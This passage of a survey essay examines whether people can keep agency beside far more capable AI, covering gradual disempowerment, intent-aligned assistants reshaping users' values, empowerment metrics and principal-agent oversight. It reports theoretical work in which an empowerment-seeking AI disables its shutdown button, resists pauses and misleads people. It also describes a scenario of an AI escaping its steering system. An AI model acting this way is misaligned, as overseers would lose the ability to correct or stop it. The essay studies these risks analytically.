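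In practice, it would be hard to tell whether an idea was closed to human minds or only difficult. If the best mathematicians spent ten years trying to understand an AI's theory and failed, the theory might be beyond human minds, or they might need better notation and another twenty years. Long division was hard in Roman numerals but is routine for children who use Arabic ones. Some ideas could be closed to people simply because they require someone to hold too many parts in mind at once or to study for longer than a lifetime.

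Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect many of AI's concepts to be hard for people to internalise, even if AI systems become much better at explaining themselves. Cognitive extension could let people use these concepts anyway. A chemist might design drugs with a theory that only her AI system represents, and defenders of the extended mind might say that she and the system understand it together. But if she cannot explain the theory or tell when it has been misapplied, her range has widened only in the sense that she can do more by relying on the system.

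### Changing the brain itself

Another way to reach more ideas would be to enhance the brain with drugs, genetic changes or implants. Levin expects that within a decade or two people will have neuroprosthetics that improve thinking, add new senses or connect one mind with another, though the evidence so far is much more modest.

Drugs are the easiest method to test. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found average improvements of about 0.1 of a standard deviation for modafinil and 0.2 for methylphenidate (Ritalin). On an IQ scale, this would be two or three points. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers the hard problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On stimulants, they worked harder but made worse choices. These trials tested single doses, so they cannot show what years of use would do.

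Parents using in-vitro fertilisation can already achieve a weak form of genetic enhancement by choosing among embryos. Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that, with the genetic predictors of the time, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would yield about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. Better predictors would increase the gain. Editing genes for intelligence would be much harder, since thousands of variants each have a tiny effect and many of them also affect other traits.

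Brain-computer interfaces have achieved the most striking results, but mainly by restoring lost abilities. Implanted electrodes have let paralysed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text. These devices carry signals out of the brain for actions the person already intends. To help a healthy person reason better, engineers would need to know how the brain represents a line of reasoning and how to put something useful into the brain. Whether such devices might one day merge humans and AI into a single kind of being is partly a question about evolution.

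Evolution also supplies an objection to enhancement in general. If a simple change could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced it already, so any such change is likely to do hidden harm. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg take this objection seriously but describe three situations in which it fails. Conditions may have changed, so that a brain that burns more energy is no longer a danger to someone with plenty of food. Natural selection favours traits that help people reproduce, and skill at mathematics may not be one of them. And some designs, such as a radio link to a computer, could not evolve through a series of small inherited changes.

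The objection is therefore stronger against stimulants than against implants, because stimulants adjust chemistry that natural selection has worked on for millions of years. The objection also fits the small and mixed results of the drug trials. A further problem with genetic selection is that it takes time. An embryo chosen in 2026 will become an adult in about 2045, and an advantage of two or three points would not help that person much in understanding an idea that the most able people alive had failed to understand.

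## The case that people will lose agency even if their minds stay sharp

When an AI system takes over a hospital pharmacist's work, she loses leverage even if her mind stays sharp. Several writers expect the same to happen to whole populations.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, so whoever is in charge has to keep people healthy and willing to cooperate. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been able to run without them.

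Most people can buy things because they can do work that others will pay for. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If machines do the same work more cheaply, people will lose their wages, and companies will have less reason to make what people want. A company whose managers check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but nothing comparable for AI. And if students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, so employers may run short of people before machines can do the work.

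The steady 60% could equally reassure an optimist, since it lasted through electrification and the arrival of computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply, as sceptics do about calculators, that AI could also take over the harder work that earlier machines left to people.

Trade with machines can leave people with something useful to do without paying them enough to outbid the machines for land and energy. The optimistic argument from trade theory is that even if one country makes everything more efficiently than another, both can gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. In the comments beneath Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny*, one reader applies this to people and superintelligent machines, and another replies that people use resources that could support more machines. If a machine can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year and a person can make one of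 either, together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two machines can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. Owning shares in the machines might prevent absolute disempowerment for a while. But they cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

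Culture has depended on people in a different way, because beliefs need people to hold them. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has put a rough limit on how harmful a lasting ideology can be. If AI systems also write, spread and respond to ideas, a belief could thrive while the people around it suffer. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, though, and people did much of the spreading.

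Human culture could also flourish while losing influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and reach more people than their predecessors, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### A state that no longer taxes work

A hypothetical country raises most of its revenue by taxing wages and what wage-earners spend. If its government lets the schools decay, it will eventually have fewer skilled workers to tax. A month-long general strike would empty the treasury. Then, over thirty years, machines take over most of the work, until a dozen AI companies provide 90% of the revenue. The government uses the money to pay every citizen a comfortable income.

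Little seems wrong at first, and elections continue. Then profits fall and the finance minister has to save money. Cutting school budgets no longer threatens future revenue, but raising taxes on the companies might drive them abroad. Citizens can protest, but a strike would cost the treasury almost nothing, and the protesters live on payments from the government they oppose. If the state has also automated its police, there are no officers who could refuse an order to clear the streets.

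Kulveit and colleagues support this reasoning with the example of rentier states, which fund themselves largely from income such as oil revenue. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and untaxed citizens take less part in politics. But the evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exports were associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway discovered oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, though it already had strong institutions and still taxes its citizens' work. The comparison may also understate the danger from AI, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries.

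Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. Most do no paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Elections can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But that protection depends on election officials counting the votes, judges upholding the result and soldiers accepting it, and at present these are all people. A country that automates its factories but keeps people in these posts is therefore much safer than one that automates both.

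### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on the state to restrain companies, or on public opinion to restrain the state, can move the problem elsewhere. Paying citizens out of AI profits makes up for lost wages but leaves them dependent on the government. Letting the government regulate AI-generated propaganda gives it more power over what citizens believe. Giving voters more direct power makes the state more responsive to public opinion, which AI may by then be shaping. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. None of this requires companies and ministries to conspire, because each has its own reasons to use more AI.

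Kulveit and colleagues' boldest claim is that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, even if people remain alive and prosperous. They point out that delegating decisions to machines does not by itself meet this definition, because people might keep the right to overrule the machines, alternatives to using them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why all of these would fail.

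Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible ways people could lose agency, such as through automated policing and laws too complex for people to understand. They do not estimate how likely this is. They rely on economic statistics, historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, because nobody has yet observed a society go through such a change.

### An assistant that does what its user wants

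People might also lose agency without any pressure from employers or governments. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this could happen to a single person using a truthful AI system that tries to do what she intends. They define agency as the ability to select future goals that serve one's well-being. Under this definition, agency depends mainly on whether a person has several worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to achieve the one she picks.

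They express a person's agency at time *t* as a sum:

*F*ₜ = *f*(*g*₁,ₜ) + *f*(*g*₂,ₜ) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ,ₜ)

Each *g* is a goal open to her, and *f* scores it by how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. An intent-aligned system, by their definition, chooses the action it predicts she will judge best, given her intention. Its objective does not include *F*, so the system incurs no penalty for narrowing what she wants if that makes her approval easier to earn.

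Their remedy is to make the system weigh her future agency separately from her approval. After each action, it would add up the scores of her goals again, multiplying the score of any goal that had lost value by a penalty factor, ζ. As written, the formula adds no extra penalty when a goal is lost completely, because that goal scores zero, and zero multiplied by any finite ζ is still zero. Penalising the size of the drop would fix this.

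Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that pay equally well on average. When only random events affect how much she values each action, she continues to use all four at similar rates over 10,000 rounds. They then add an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates she values most. Each recommendation raises the value she places on that action by one two-hundredth of the size of the random influences. Eventually she is left with a single action, because the small pushes in the same direction add up while the random influences tend to cancel out. She also collects more reward than before, so she is better off as judged by her own values, which the AI has changed.

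This outcome depends heavily on the assumption that recommendations change the simulated person's values and that nothing changes them back. In real life, boredom or disagreement from friends could do so. When the researchers limit how far the AI can shift her values, she keeps her options. The simulation therefore shows how a small, steady influence could accumulate over a lifetime, but showing that real assistants have such an influence would require measuring how much they persuade people.

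The weakest premise is that a system could be aligned with a person's intentions while changing those intentions to make them easier to satisfy. Someone who asks for help choosing a career doesn't intend to become easier to please. If she would object to such a change, a system that causes it has not done what she wanted. Mitelut and colleagues nearly concede this in a footnote, where they accept intent alignment as long as it includes preserving people's long-term agency.

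A better argument rests on the difference between feeling in control and being in control. People often misjudge whether they caused an outcome, and they may not notice that their choices have narrowed. An AI trained to win their approval could then reduce their options without losing that approval. This is a serious worry about using approval to measure what people intend, but it does not show that an AI that followed their real intentions would deplete their agency. It also complicates the proposed remedy of protecting people's options, because if people cannot judge their own loss of agency, they must rely on an AI to decide which options deserve protection.

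### A world that runs well without people

Even if machines are faithful and institutions remain fair, human choices might stop mattering because machines do everything better. Nick Bostrom imagines such a "solved world" in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people have no jobs, from deep redundancy, in which almost all practical effort is pointless. Machines could keep a person fit while she sleeps and put new knowledge straight into her brain. Even caring for a child might harm the child slightly compared with leaving the care to a perfect artificial parent, according to a passage quoted by The Independent.

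In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft body in shape. Without that necessity, people would have to find another structure for their lives. He suggests that pleasure, beauty and understanding would still be available, along with "artificial purpose". Golfers, for example, already accept an arbitrary goal and an inconvenient way of reaching it, when they could carry the ball to the hole.

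Whether this is a loss depends partly on whether a life gets its meaning from what a person brings about. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. People in a solved world would not meet that condition if machines would have produced the same value anyway. Bostrom asks why it should not be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Someone who thinks it is enough can see a solved world as an improvement, since people would have more good things to appreciate and more time to appreciate them.

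Yudkowsky thinks people also need to matter. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent Minds run a society of healthy, long-lived people. Those people want to feel useful, but the Minds could do all their work faster and better. He doesn't think inventing roles for the people would help. He would prefer to keep superintelligent minds off the "playing field" while people gradually become more intelligent, or to create people who don't mind having superiors. A reader objects that people would want to improve at different speeds, so the fastest could soon overshadow everyone else.

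One possible compromise is for AI to leave problems for people to solve. David Udell objects in *David Udell's Shortform* that a discovery isn't pioneering if an AI had to avoid spoiling it, though he allows that people could still lead meaningful lives if mattering to their own community is enough. In *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the reviewer finds the same difficulty in Bostrom's answers. Bostrom suggests, for example, that somebody could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the climb real consequences. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, but also observes that most people today get by without making any unique contribution to the world.

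Some acts matter because of who performs them. A machine cannot fulfil a grandmother's wish that her own grandchildren remember her, and a girl may want her father to teach her to read even if a machine would do it faster. People would also still disagree about what to aim for. The reviewer's example is whether a solved world should let people climb mountains with no possibility of rescue. If citizens decide that question and the machines carry out the decision, their choice matters. The argument from redundancy is therefore much stronger for choices about means than for choices about aims. It would extend to aims only if people let machines choose those too.

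The writer Calum Chace doubts that a world with no problems left to solve is possible, because each solution so far has revealed new ones. Even if he is right, this may not help people much, because machines might be better at solving the new problems too.

Bostrom's remedies are also meant to give people meaning, not power. A woman who plays golf, loves her family and appreciates great art may have a meaningful life without any say in whether she can keep living that way. Her lack of say is a large worry unless the world is certain to stay well run.

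### Gorillas and children

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas are no less intelligent than they were before humans spread, but their survival now depends largely on what humans do. Humans put them at risk without needing to hate them, because they wanted the forest for farms and timber.

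The gorilla analogy shows that a species can lose control of its future without any decline in its abilities, and that kind treatment does little to change this. Conservationists have helped mountain gorillas recover to more than 1,000, but the gorillas have no say in conservation policy. The analogy is weak as a prediction about AI because gorillas did not design humans, choose what humans would want or write laws before humans arrived. People can do all three with machines, though they may do them badly.

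The comparison between people and children can hold even if the machines mean well. Good guardians let a child choose her friends and hobbies but stop her from making dangerous mistakes. A similar relationship appears in Yudkowsky's complaint that the four children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia are "just along for the ride", since they fight the White Witch but the lion Aslan defeats her.

Parents, however, can justify overruling a six-year-old partly because they are preparing her to make her own decisions, and they expect to step back as she grows up. Superior machines would have no such reason to step back unless people could greatly enhance their minds. A closer comparison is an adult under permanent guardianship, which disability campaigners have long opposed even when the guardian means well. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises disabled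 people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to exercise it. Less capable people can therefore keep the right to decide if more capable people agree to respect it, but machines might not.

### Whether people would resist

Most accounts of gradual disempowerment describe very little conflict. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this their central mistake. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He argues that every feedback loop in their scenario increases the danger.

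Jedlička builds his alternative from social mechanisms, the recurrent causal processes through which people and institutions shape the use of a technology. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, whatever the state of its accounts. People may likewise act on their expectations of AI long before it can replace them. Workers could strike and voters could form new parties, and their opponents would organise in response. Some countries would adopt AI faster than others. Individuals might grow attached to AI systems, or show what psychologists call reactance, an urge to resist threats to their freedom. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expected approach of superior AI.

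The timing he describes matters because a general strike in the imaginary country that stops taxing work would be a powerful threat in the fifth year but a feeble one in the thirtieth. If fear of AI leads people to organise early, they will do so while employers and governments still depend on them. But Jedlička does not show that such a conflict would end well, and a government that fears unrest has an extra reason to automate its police.

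Kulveit and colleagues also say more about resistance than he suggests. They ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it, and they suggest regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms that favour human influence. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the greater the incentive to get round it.

The best reply to Jedlička builds on that point. The negative feedback he describes may exist but still be too weak, because resistance would have to succeed in most of the powerful countries and continue for generations, since any country that held back could fall behind its rivals.

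The strength of this argument depends on how much a country would lose by refusing AI. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of protest, while China continued to build them, and Germany remained rich and independent. If a country loses no more than that by giving up some uses of AI, local resistance could last. Kulveit and colleagues expect far greater losses, because AI could improve almost every industry as well as the armed forces. The losses would also grow gradually as AI improved, so a country that could easily refuse in one decade might find refusal ruinous in the next.

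## The case that people can keep agency beside far more capable systems

A country that cannot realistically refuse AI might still be able to direct it. Knowing less than someone does not by itself mean losing control over what they do, and people already direct others who know more than they do. Shareholders who could not run an airline appoint the directors who run it, patients decide whether to have operations they could not perform, and voters choose governments whose daily work few of them follow.

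### What the weaker party needs

Economists analyse such arrangements with principal-agent theory. The principal is the person who hands over a task, and the agent is the person who does it for her. The agent knows things she doesn't, and his interests may differ from hers. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend surgery, and his patient cannot easily tell whether she needs it. Three things can protect her:

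- Aligned aims: he does well when she does, or he cares what happens to her.
- Checkable results: she can tell how well things went, even if she can't follow how he did it.
- Power to dismiss: she can replace him at a bearable cost.

A strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. Shareholders don't need to trust their directors' motives if they can vote out the board and auditors check the accounts. Patients have more trouble checking their doctors' work, because a patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment cured her. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that this is why medicine relies heavily on trust and professional ethics.

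As AI systems get further ahead of people, their results become harder to check, some much sooner than others. A woman who could not design a vaccine can still count how many vaccinated people fall ill, but she cannot check a pension reform this way if its effects will take sixty years to appear. She could have a second AI system check the first, which would help if the two tend to make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones if they learned from similar data.

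People can dismiss whoever is in charge only if someone else can take over. A board can sack a chief executive because other people can run the company. If only AI systems can run the electricity grid, people can only replace one AI system with another, and they still need to know when to do it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, would give up the power to dismiss AI systems. TechCentral.ie reports that he wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But a baby has no say in where the family lives, so Hinton's model would give people care without much agency.

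Aligned aims alone would then have to provide what all three protections provide. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that they would be enough. He imagines humans who sincerely serve ants, and assumes that any technical problem in making them do so can be solved. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters to kill. In another, the humans may only give the ants information. They can report where a predator is but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus wipes out many colonies. In a third, a council of humans debates whether ants would want to travel near the speed of light if they could understand physics. If the humans may only take actions that ants understand, they can't give most of the help they are capable of, but without that limit the ants have little say in what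 the humans do.

People are better placed beside far more capable AI systems than ants are beside people, because people can ask questions and learn ideas they would never have come up with. They can also direct work they don't understand if they can describe the result they want. A couple can tell an architect that they want a warm house with low bills, and know after one winter whether they have it. Delegation becomes much harder when people could not describe or recognise the best options.

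People's good record of delegating to experts also comes from societies where people are roughly equal in ability. A surgeon knows more about surgery than his patient, but he needs other people to fix his boiler and teach his children, and judges as clever as he is can punish him for fraud. A system that was better than people in every field would not need them in this way. So the record is good evidence that people can direct a specialist, but weaker evidence that they could direct a system better than them at everything.

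### The cortex and the limbic system

Elon Musk has suggested that a more capable system already serves a less capable one in the human brain. "The cortex is mostly in service to the limbic system," he said in 2018, according to organism.earth's *Elon Musk*. The cortex is the brain's outer layer and does much of our reasoning and planning. "Limbic system" is a loose name for deeper structures involved in emotion and in drives such as hunger and fear. On this view, people use most of their intelligence to satisfy drives they share with much simpler animals. Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, hopes AI will become a third layer. According to Inverse, he said this layer could be "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" and still coexist peacefully with the other two.

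All vertebrates share a basic brain plan that includes both cortex and deeper structures, according to *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014), and neuroscientists no longer think of the brain as an old emotional core with a thinking layer added on top. The neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, appeared later, in mammals about 200 million years ago, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and the cortex now accounts for 80% of human brain volume. Influence runs both ways between the cortex and the structures beneath it. The traditional view was that the cortex controlled those structures, while Musk claims the reverse. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) supports part of his claim, since it describes the frontal cortex as relying heavily on deeper structures for the motivation and emotion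 that guide its choice of actions.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more careful version. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and parts of several deeper structures, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and, in the words of Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, sets the "goals, priorities, and reward signals" that shape what the other part learns. The hypothalamus has no concept of a mortgage, but being cold and hungry can lead a person to want a house. If Byrnes is right, a simple system can shape the aims of a far more capable one without understanding it.

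The arrangement between the cortex and hypothalamus is stable partly because they share one body. If the cortex let the hypothalamus starve, it would starve too, and neither can leave. An AI system, by contrast, could run on its own hardware without people. Even within one body, people override their drives when they go on hunger strike or take vows of celibacy. In the discussion beneath *Inner alignment in the brain*, a LessWrong post about building AI on this plan, one participant expects that without careful effort the cortex-like part would eventually become clever enough to undermine the steering part, locking in whatever values it held at that point. He suggests that the steering part need not be simple, since less powerful AIs could steer more powerful ones, and that engineers could try to design the system from the start to have no wish to escape its steering.

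The analogy has a further problem even if the third layer serves people faithfully. The hypothalamus doesn't weigh options or make plans, so a person in its position would be well looked after but decide almost nothing. *Alignment as Neural Integration* proposes an AI layer that remains accountable to people's motivational and emotional systems. A comment on that post points out that human morals sometimes involve frustrating one's own desires. For example, someone fasting for religious reasons would not want an AI to serve her appetite. To preserve her agency, the system would have to defer to her reasoning as well as her drives, even though it reasons better than she does.

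### Decisions that only the person can make

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that no superior system can replace a person in working out what she would decide. It starts from a puzzle about free will: the laws of physics govern everything a person does, yet most people still think her decisions are her own. Similarly, a superintelligence might predict her actions or carry them out for her without removing her influence over them.

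Unlike physics, a superintelligence could try to change Ana's mind. Suppose she must decide whether to take a drug that would remove her grief for her dead brother. A superintelligence could probably talk her into either answer, so what she says after a conversation with it is poor evidence of what she would decide for herself. The post proposes looking instead at many lives that Ana might lead. In one she talks the question over with her sister, and in another she thinks about it alone for a year. Lives in which a brilliant swindler deceives her, or something rewrites her brain, don't count. What she decides in the remaining lives, taken together, is her own legitimate decision.

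A superintelligence can't improve on this answer, because what Ana would decide depends on her own reasoning, and a system that skips it is answering a different question. This is unlike predicting whether a bridge will stand, which a superintelligence may know more about than any engineer because the result doesn't depend on the engineer. The system also can't help Ana reach her answer, because the decision would then be partly the system's. The exception is when she asks for help within one of the hypothetical lives.

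The case depends heavily on the difference between predicting a person and steering her. A contributor to the discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* gives the example of someone drinking a glass of water. If sipping at 10:04:22 were very slightly better than sipping at 10:04:25, a system that optimised everything would make her sip at 10:04:22. A system with some slack in its preferences might foresee her sip but leave the timing to her. Another contributor imagines a system that could manipulate people but does not want to. Both replies make the idea of human control coherent, but neither explains how to build such a system.

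The proposal also needs a rule for which hypothetical lives are legitimate. The post mostly leaves that question to the person living those lives, which is circular unless her answers become stable. If Ana keeps her grief in 60% of the lives and gives it up in the rest, someone has to decide how to combine those choices.

A more serious objection is that such decisions may have no consequences. A superintelligence could work out exactly what Ana would decide and then ignore it. The post accepts this and compares it to an asteroid strike, which would be a disaster but would not make human decisions obsolete. The argument then protects only one part of agency, forming one's own aims. Ana is necessary in the sense that nobody can work out her decision without her, but she has no leverage, because she cannot withhold decisions that a machine can simulate.

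The LessWrong post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which people still make their own decisions but have only a tiny fraction of the resources in the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies. AI systems let them live as well as that share allows, but it is too small for them ever to grow to match the strongest AIs.

A reader of the first post has a more ordinary worry, that people will defer to AI and never learn to make decisions well. The author replies that the argument is only about whether people become unnecessary. That leaves the worry unanswered for anyone who cares about living people, especially since the author allows that humanity might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination.

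### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Empowerment is the maximum information that those actions can carry about the resulting state:

𝔈 = max *I*(*A*; *S*′), where *I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)

*A* is the agent's action and *S*′ is the state that follows. *H*(*S*′) is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is her remaining uncertainty once she knows the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action.

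Suppose a thermostat has four buttons, and each reliably produces a different temperature. If a tenant presses them equally often, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about the temperature before seeing which button she pressed and none afterward, so the tenant's empowerment is 2 bits. If two buttons give 18 degrees and the other two give 21, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the building's AI keeps the flat at 20 degrees whatever she presses, her empowerment is 0 bits, even if she is comfortable.

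*Empowerment* (2013) emphasises that the measure depends on what a person could do, not on what she does. A tenant who always presses the same button still has 2 bits of empowerment. This is a strength, because people value options they don't use. It is also a serious gap, because an assistant could persuade her to press the same button every day for life without reducing her empowerment. Empowerment covers two of the four parts of agency, real options and effects on the world, but not forming aims or being needed.

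Some evidence suggests that empowerment tracks something people care about. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at control tasks when they had more of it. The tasks were short, so the experiments cannot show whether people would still mind after a lifetime without control.

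### Machines that preserve people's options

An assistant can try to increase its user's empowerment, meaning her influence over what happens next, without knowing what she wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to AI coding assistants, which often start by helping and then go on to write the wrong functions. The researchers trained an assistant to empower the programmer without telling it her intention. In a user study, programmers preferred it to a baseline assistant. The result is promising for one kind of work, but it leaves open whether these programmers would keep their skills over a career.

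Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace information with the ability to achieve goals. For each goal a person might have, they estimate *C*, the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Someone who can achieve any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits. The parameter ζ, for which they suggest 2, rewards reliability. Ignoring delay, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

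They work out how a system that tried to increase this power would behave in simple imaginary situations. It would limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes with long menus. It would also limit how often it asked for confirmation. For example, with a person who errs 10% of the time and a discount of 1% per step, it would ask her to confirm an order once. It would make binding commitments, since people can plan better if they know what it will do.

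The same system might take away people's power to dismiss it. It would usually let people pause it, but it would tend to disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. The more useful it was, the less likely it would be to accept even a pause. Heitzig and Potham also note that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Nor would it automatically preserve people's ability to manage without it. To encourage that, they suggest making it assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random or even against human power, which would give it a reason to preserve people's unaided skills as insurance.

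This is all theory, and it depends on the system accurately modelling the world and human behaviour. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham cautiously judge that having AI promote human power, without maximising it too hard, might be safer than having it promote human welfare directly.

### Empty options

A system can give people many options that none of them want. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct an example with four goals, seven switches and three steps. An assistant can either block the goals and let the person play with the switches, or freeze the switches and let her reach any goal.

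With the switches, she has eight choices at each step, because she can flip one of the seven or leave them alone. Over three steps that gives her 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. With the goals, there are only 13 possible outcomes, or about 3.7 bits, because she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, even though she could then achieve nothing she wanted. A real example might be an app that has hundreds of settings but no way to cancel the subscription.

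Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider measuring how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. The switches score zero on this measure, but a high score doesn't mean that people get what they want. If a machine served coffee to people who ordered tea, and tea to people who ordered coffee, an observer who knew about the swap could infer each person's wish perfectly. In the paper's example, a working interface and a swapped one both score 0.9 bits, but the person succeeds 90% of the time with the first and never with the second. Real people would soon learn to order the opposite drink, so the flaw matters more where they can't see that anything is wrong, as with a policy whose results take decades to appear.

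They conclude that only measures of whether people achieve their goals give a guarantee. Such measures could help detect gradual disempowerment. An operator could compare how often users achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve one by chance, and watch whether the difference shrinks over the years. The operator would need to know users' goals, and whoever listed those goals would decide which losses counted.

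### One person's options at another's expense

Helping one person can reduce what someone else can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps a user on a five-by-five grid while a bystander pursues her own goals. In 27% to 96% of the grid layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment than she would have had beside an assistant that acted at random.

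The most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, produced both extremes. The bystander lost empowerment in 96% of layouts when the assistant tried to infer the user's goal and help her reach it, and in 27% when it tried to increase the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring version treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other version already allowed for them. The assistant could also do harm by neglect, as in one layout where it left the bystander trapped in the corner where she began because freeing her did nothing for the user.

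Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that gave equal weight to both people's empowerment on 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. The simulated people followed fixed rules, whereas real people would complain, bargain or get assistants of their own.

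Empowerment is difficult even to define for more than two people. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent measure does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another. If two families want the same house, each family's options depend on what the other does.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives the most weight to those with the least, and a parameter, ξ, sets how strong this priority is. When ξ is 3, no gain to seven other people with 1 bit of power each can make up for taking one person's last bit. When ξ is 1, the same protection holds against only one other person. No experiment can reveal the right value, because it depends on how much a society is willing to give up to protect its least powerful members. If engineers fix the value in systems that run for decades, they will be making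 a political decision for people who never voted on it.

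## Does relying on AI weaken the mind or only particular skills?

The case for narrowing stems from a fear that people who let machines think for them will get worse at thinking in general. A more modest claim is that they lose only the skills they hand over. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review by four psychologists, distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned behaviours, such as doing arithmetic or flying a plane. Basic abilities are general capacities used in almost every task, such as selective attention and working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. An accountant who forgets long division has lost a skill, whereas no longer being able to hold three figures in mind long enough to compare them would be a decline in working memory.

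Most experiments test people on the same kind of task that AI helped them with, so they provide much better evidence about particular skills than about the mind in general.

### A quarter of an hour with AI

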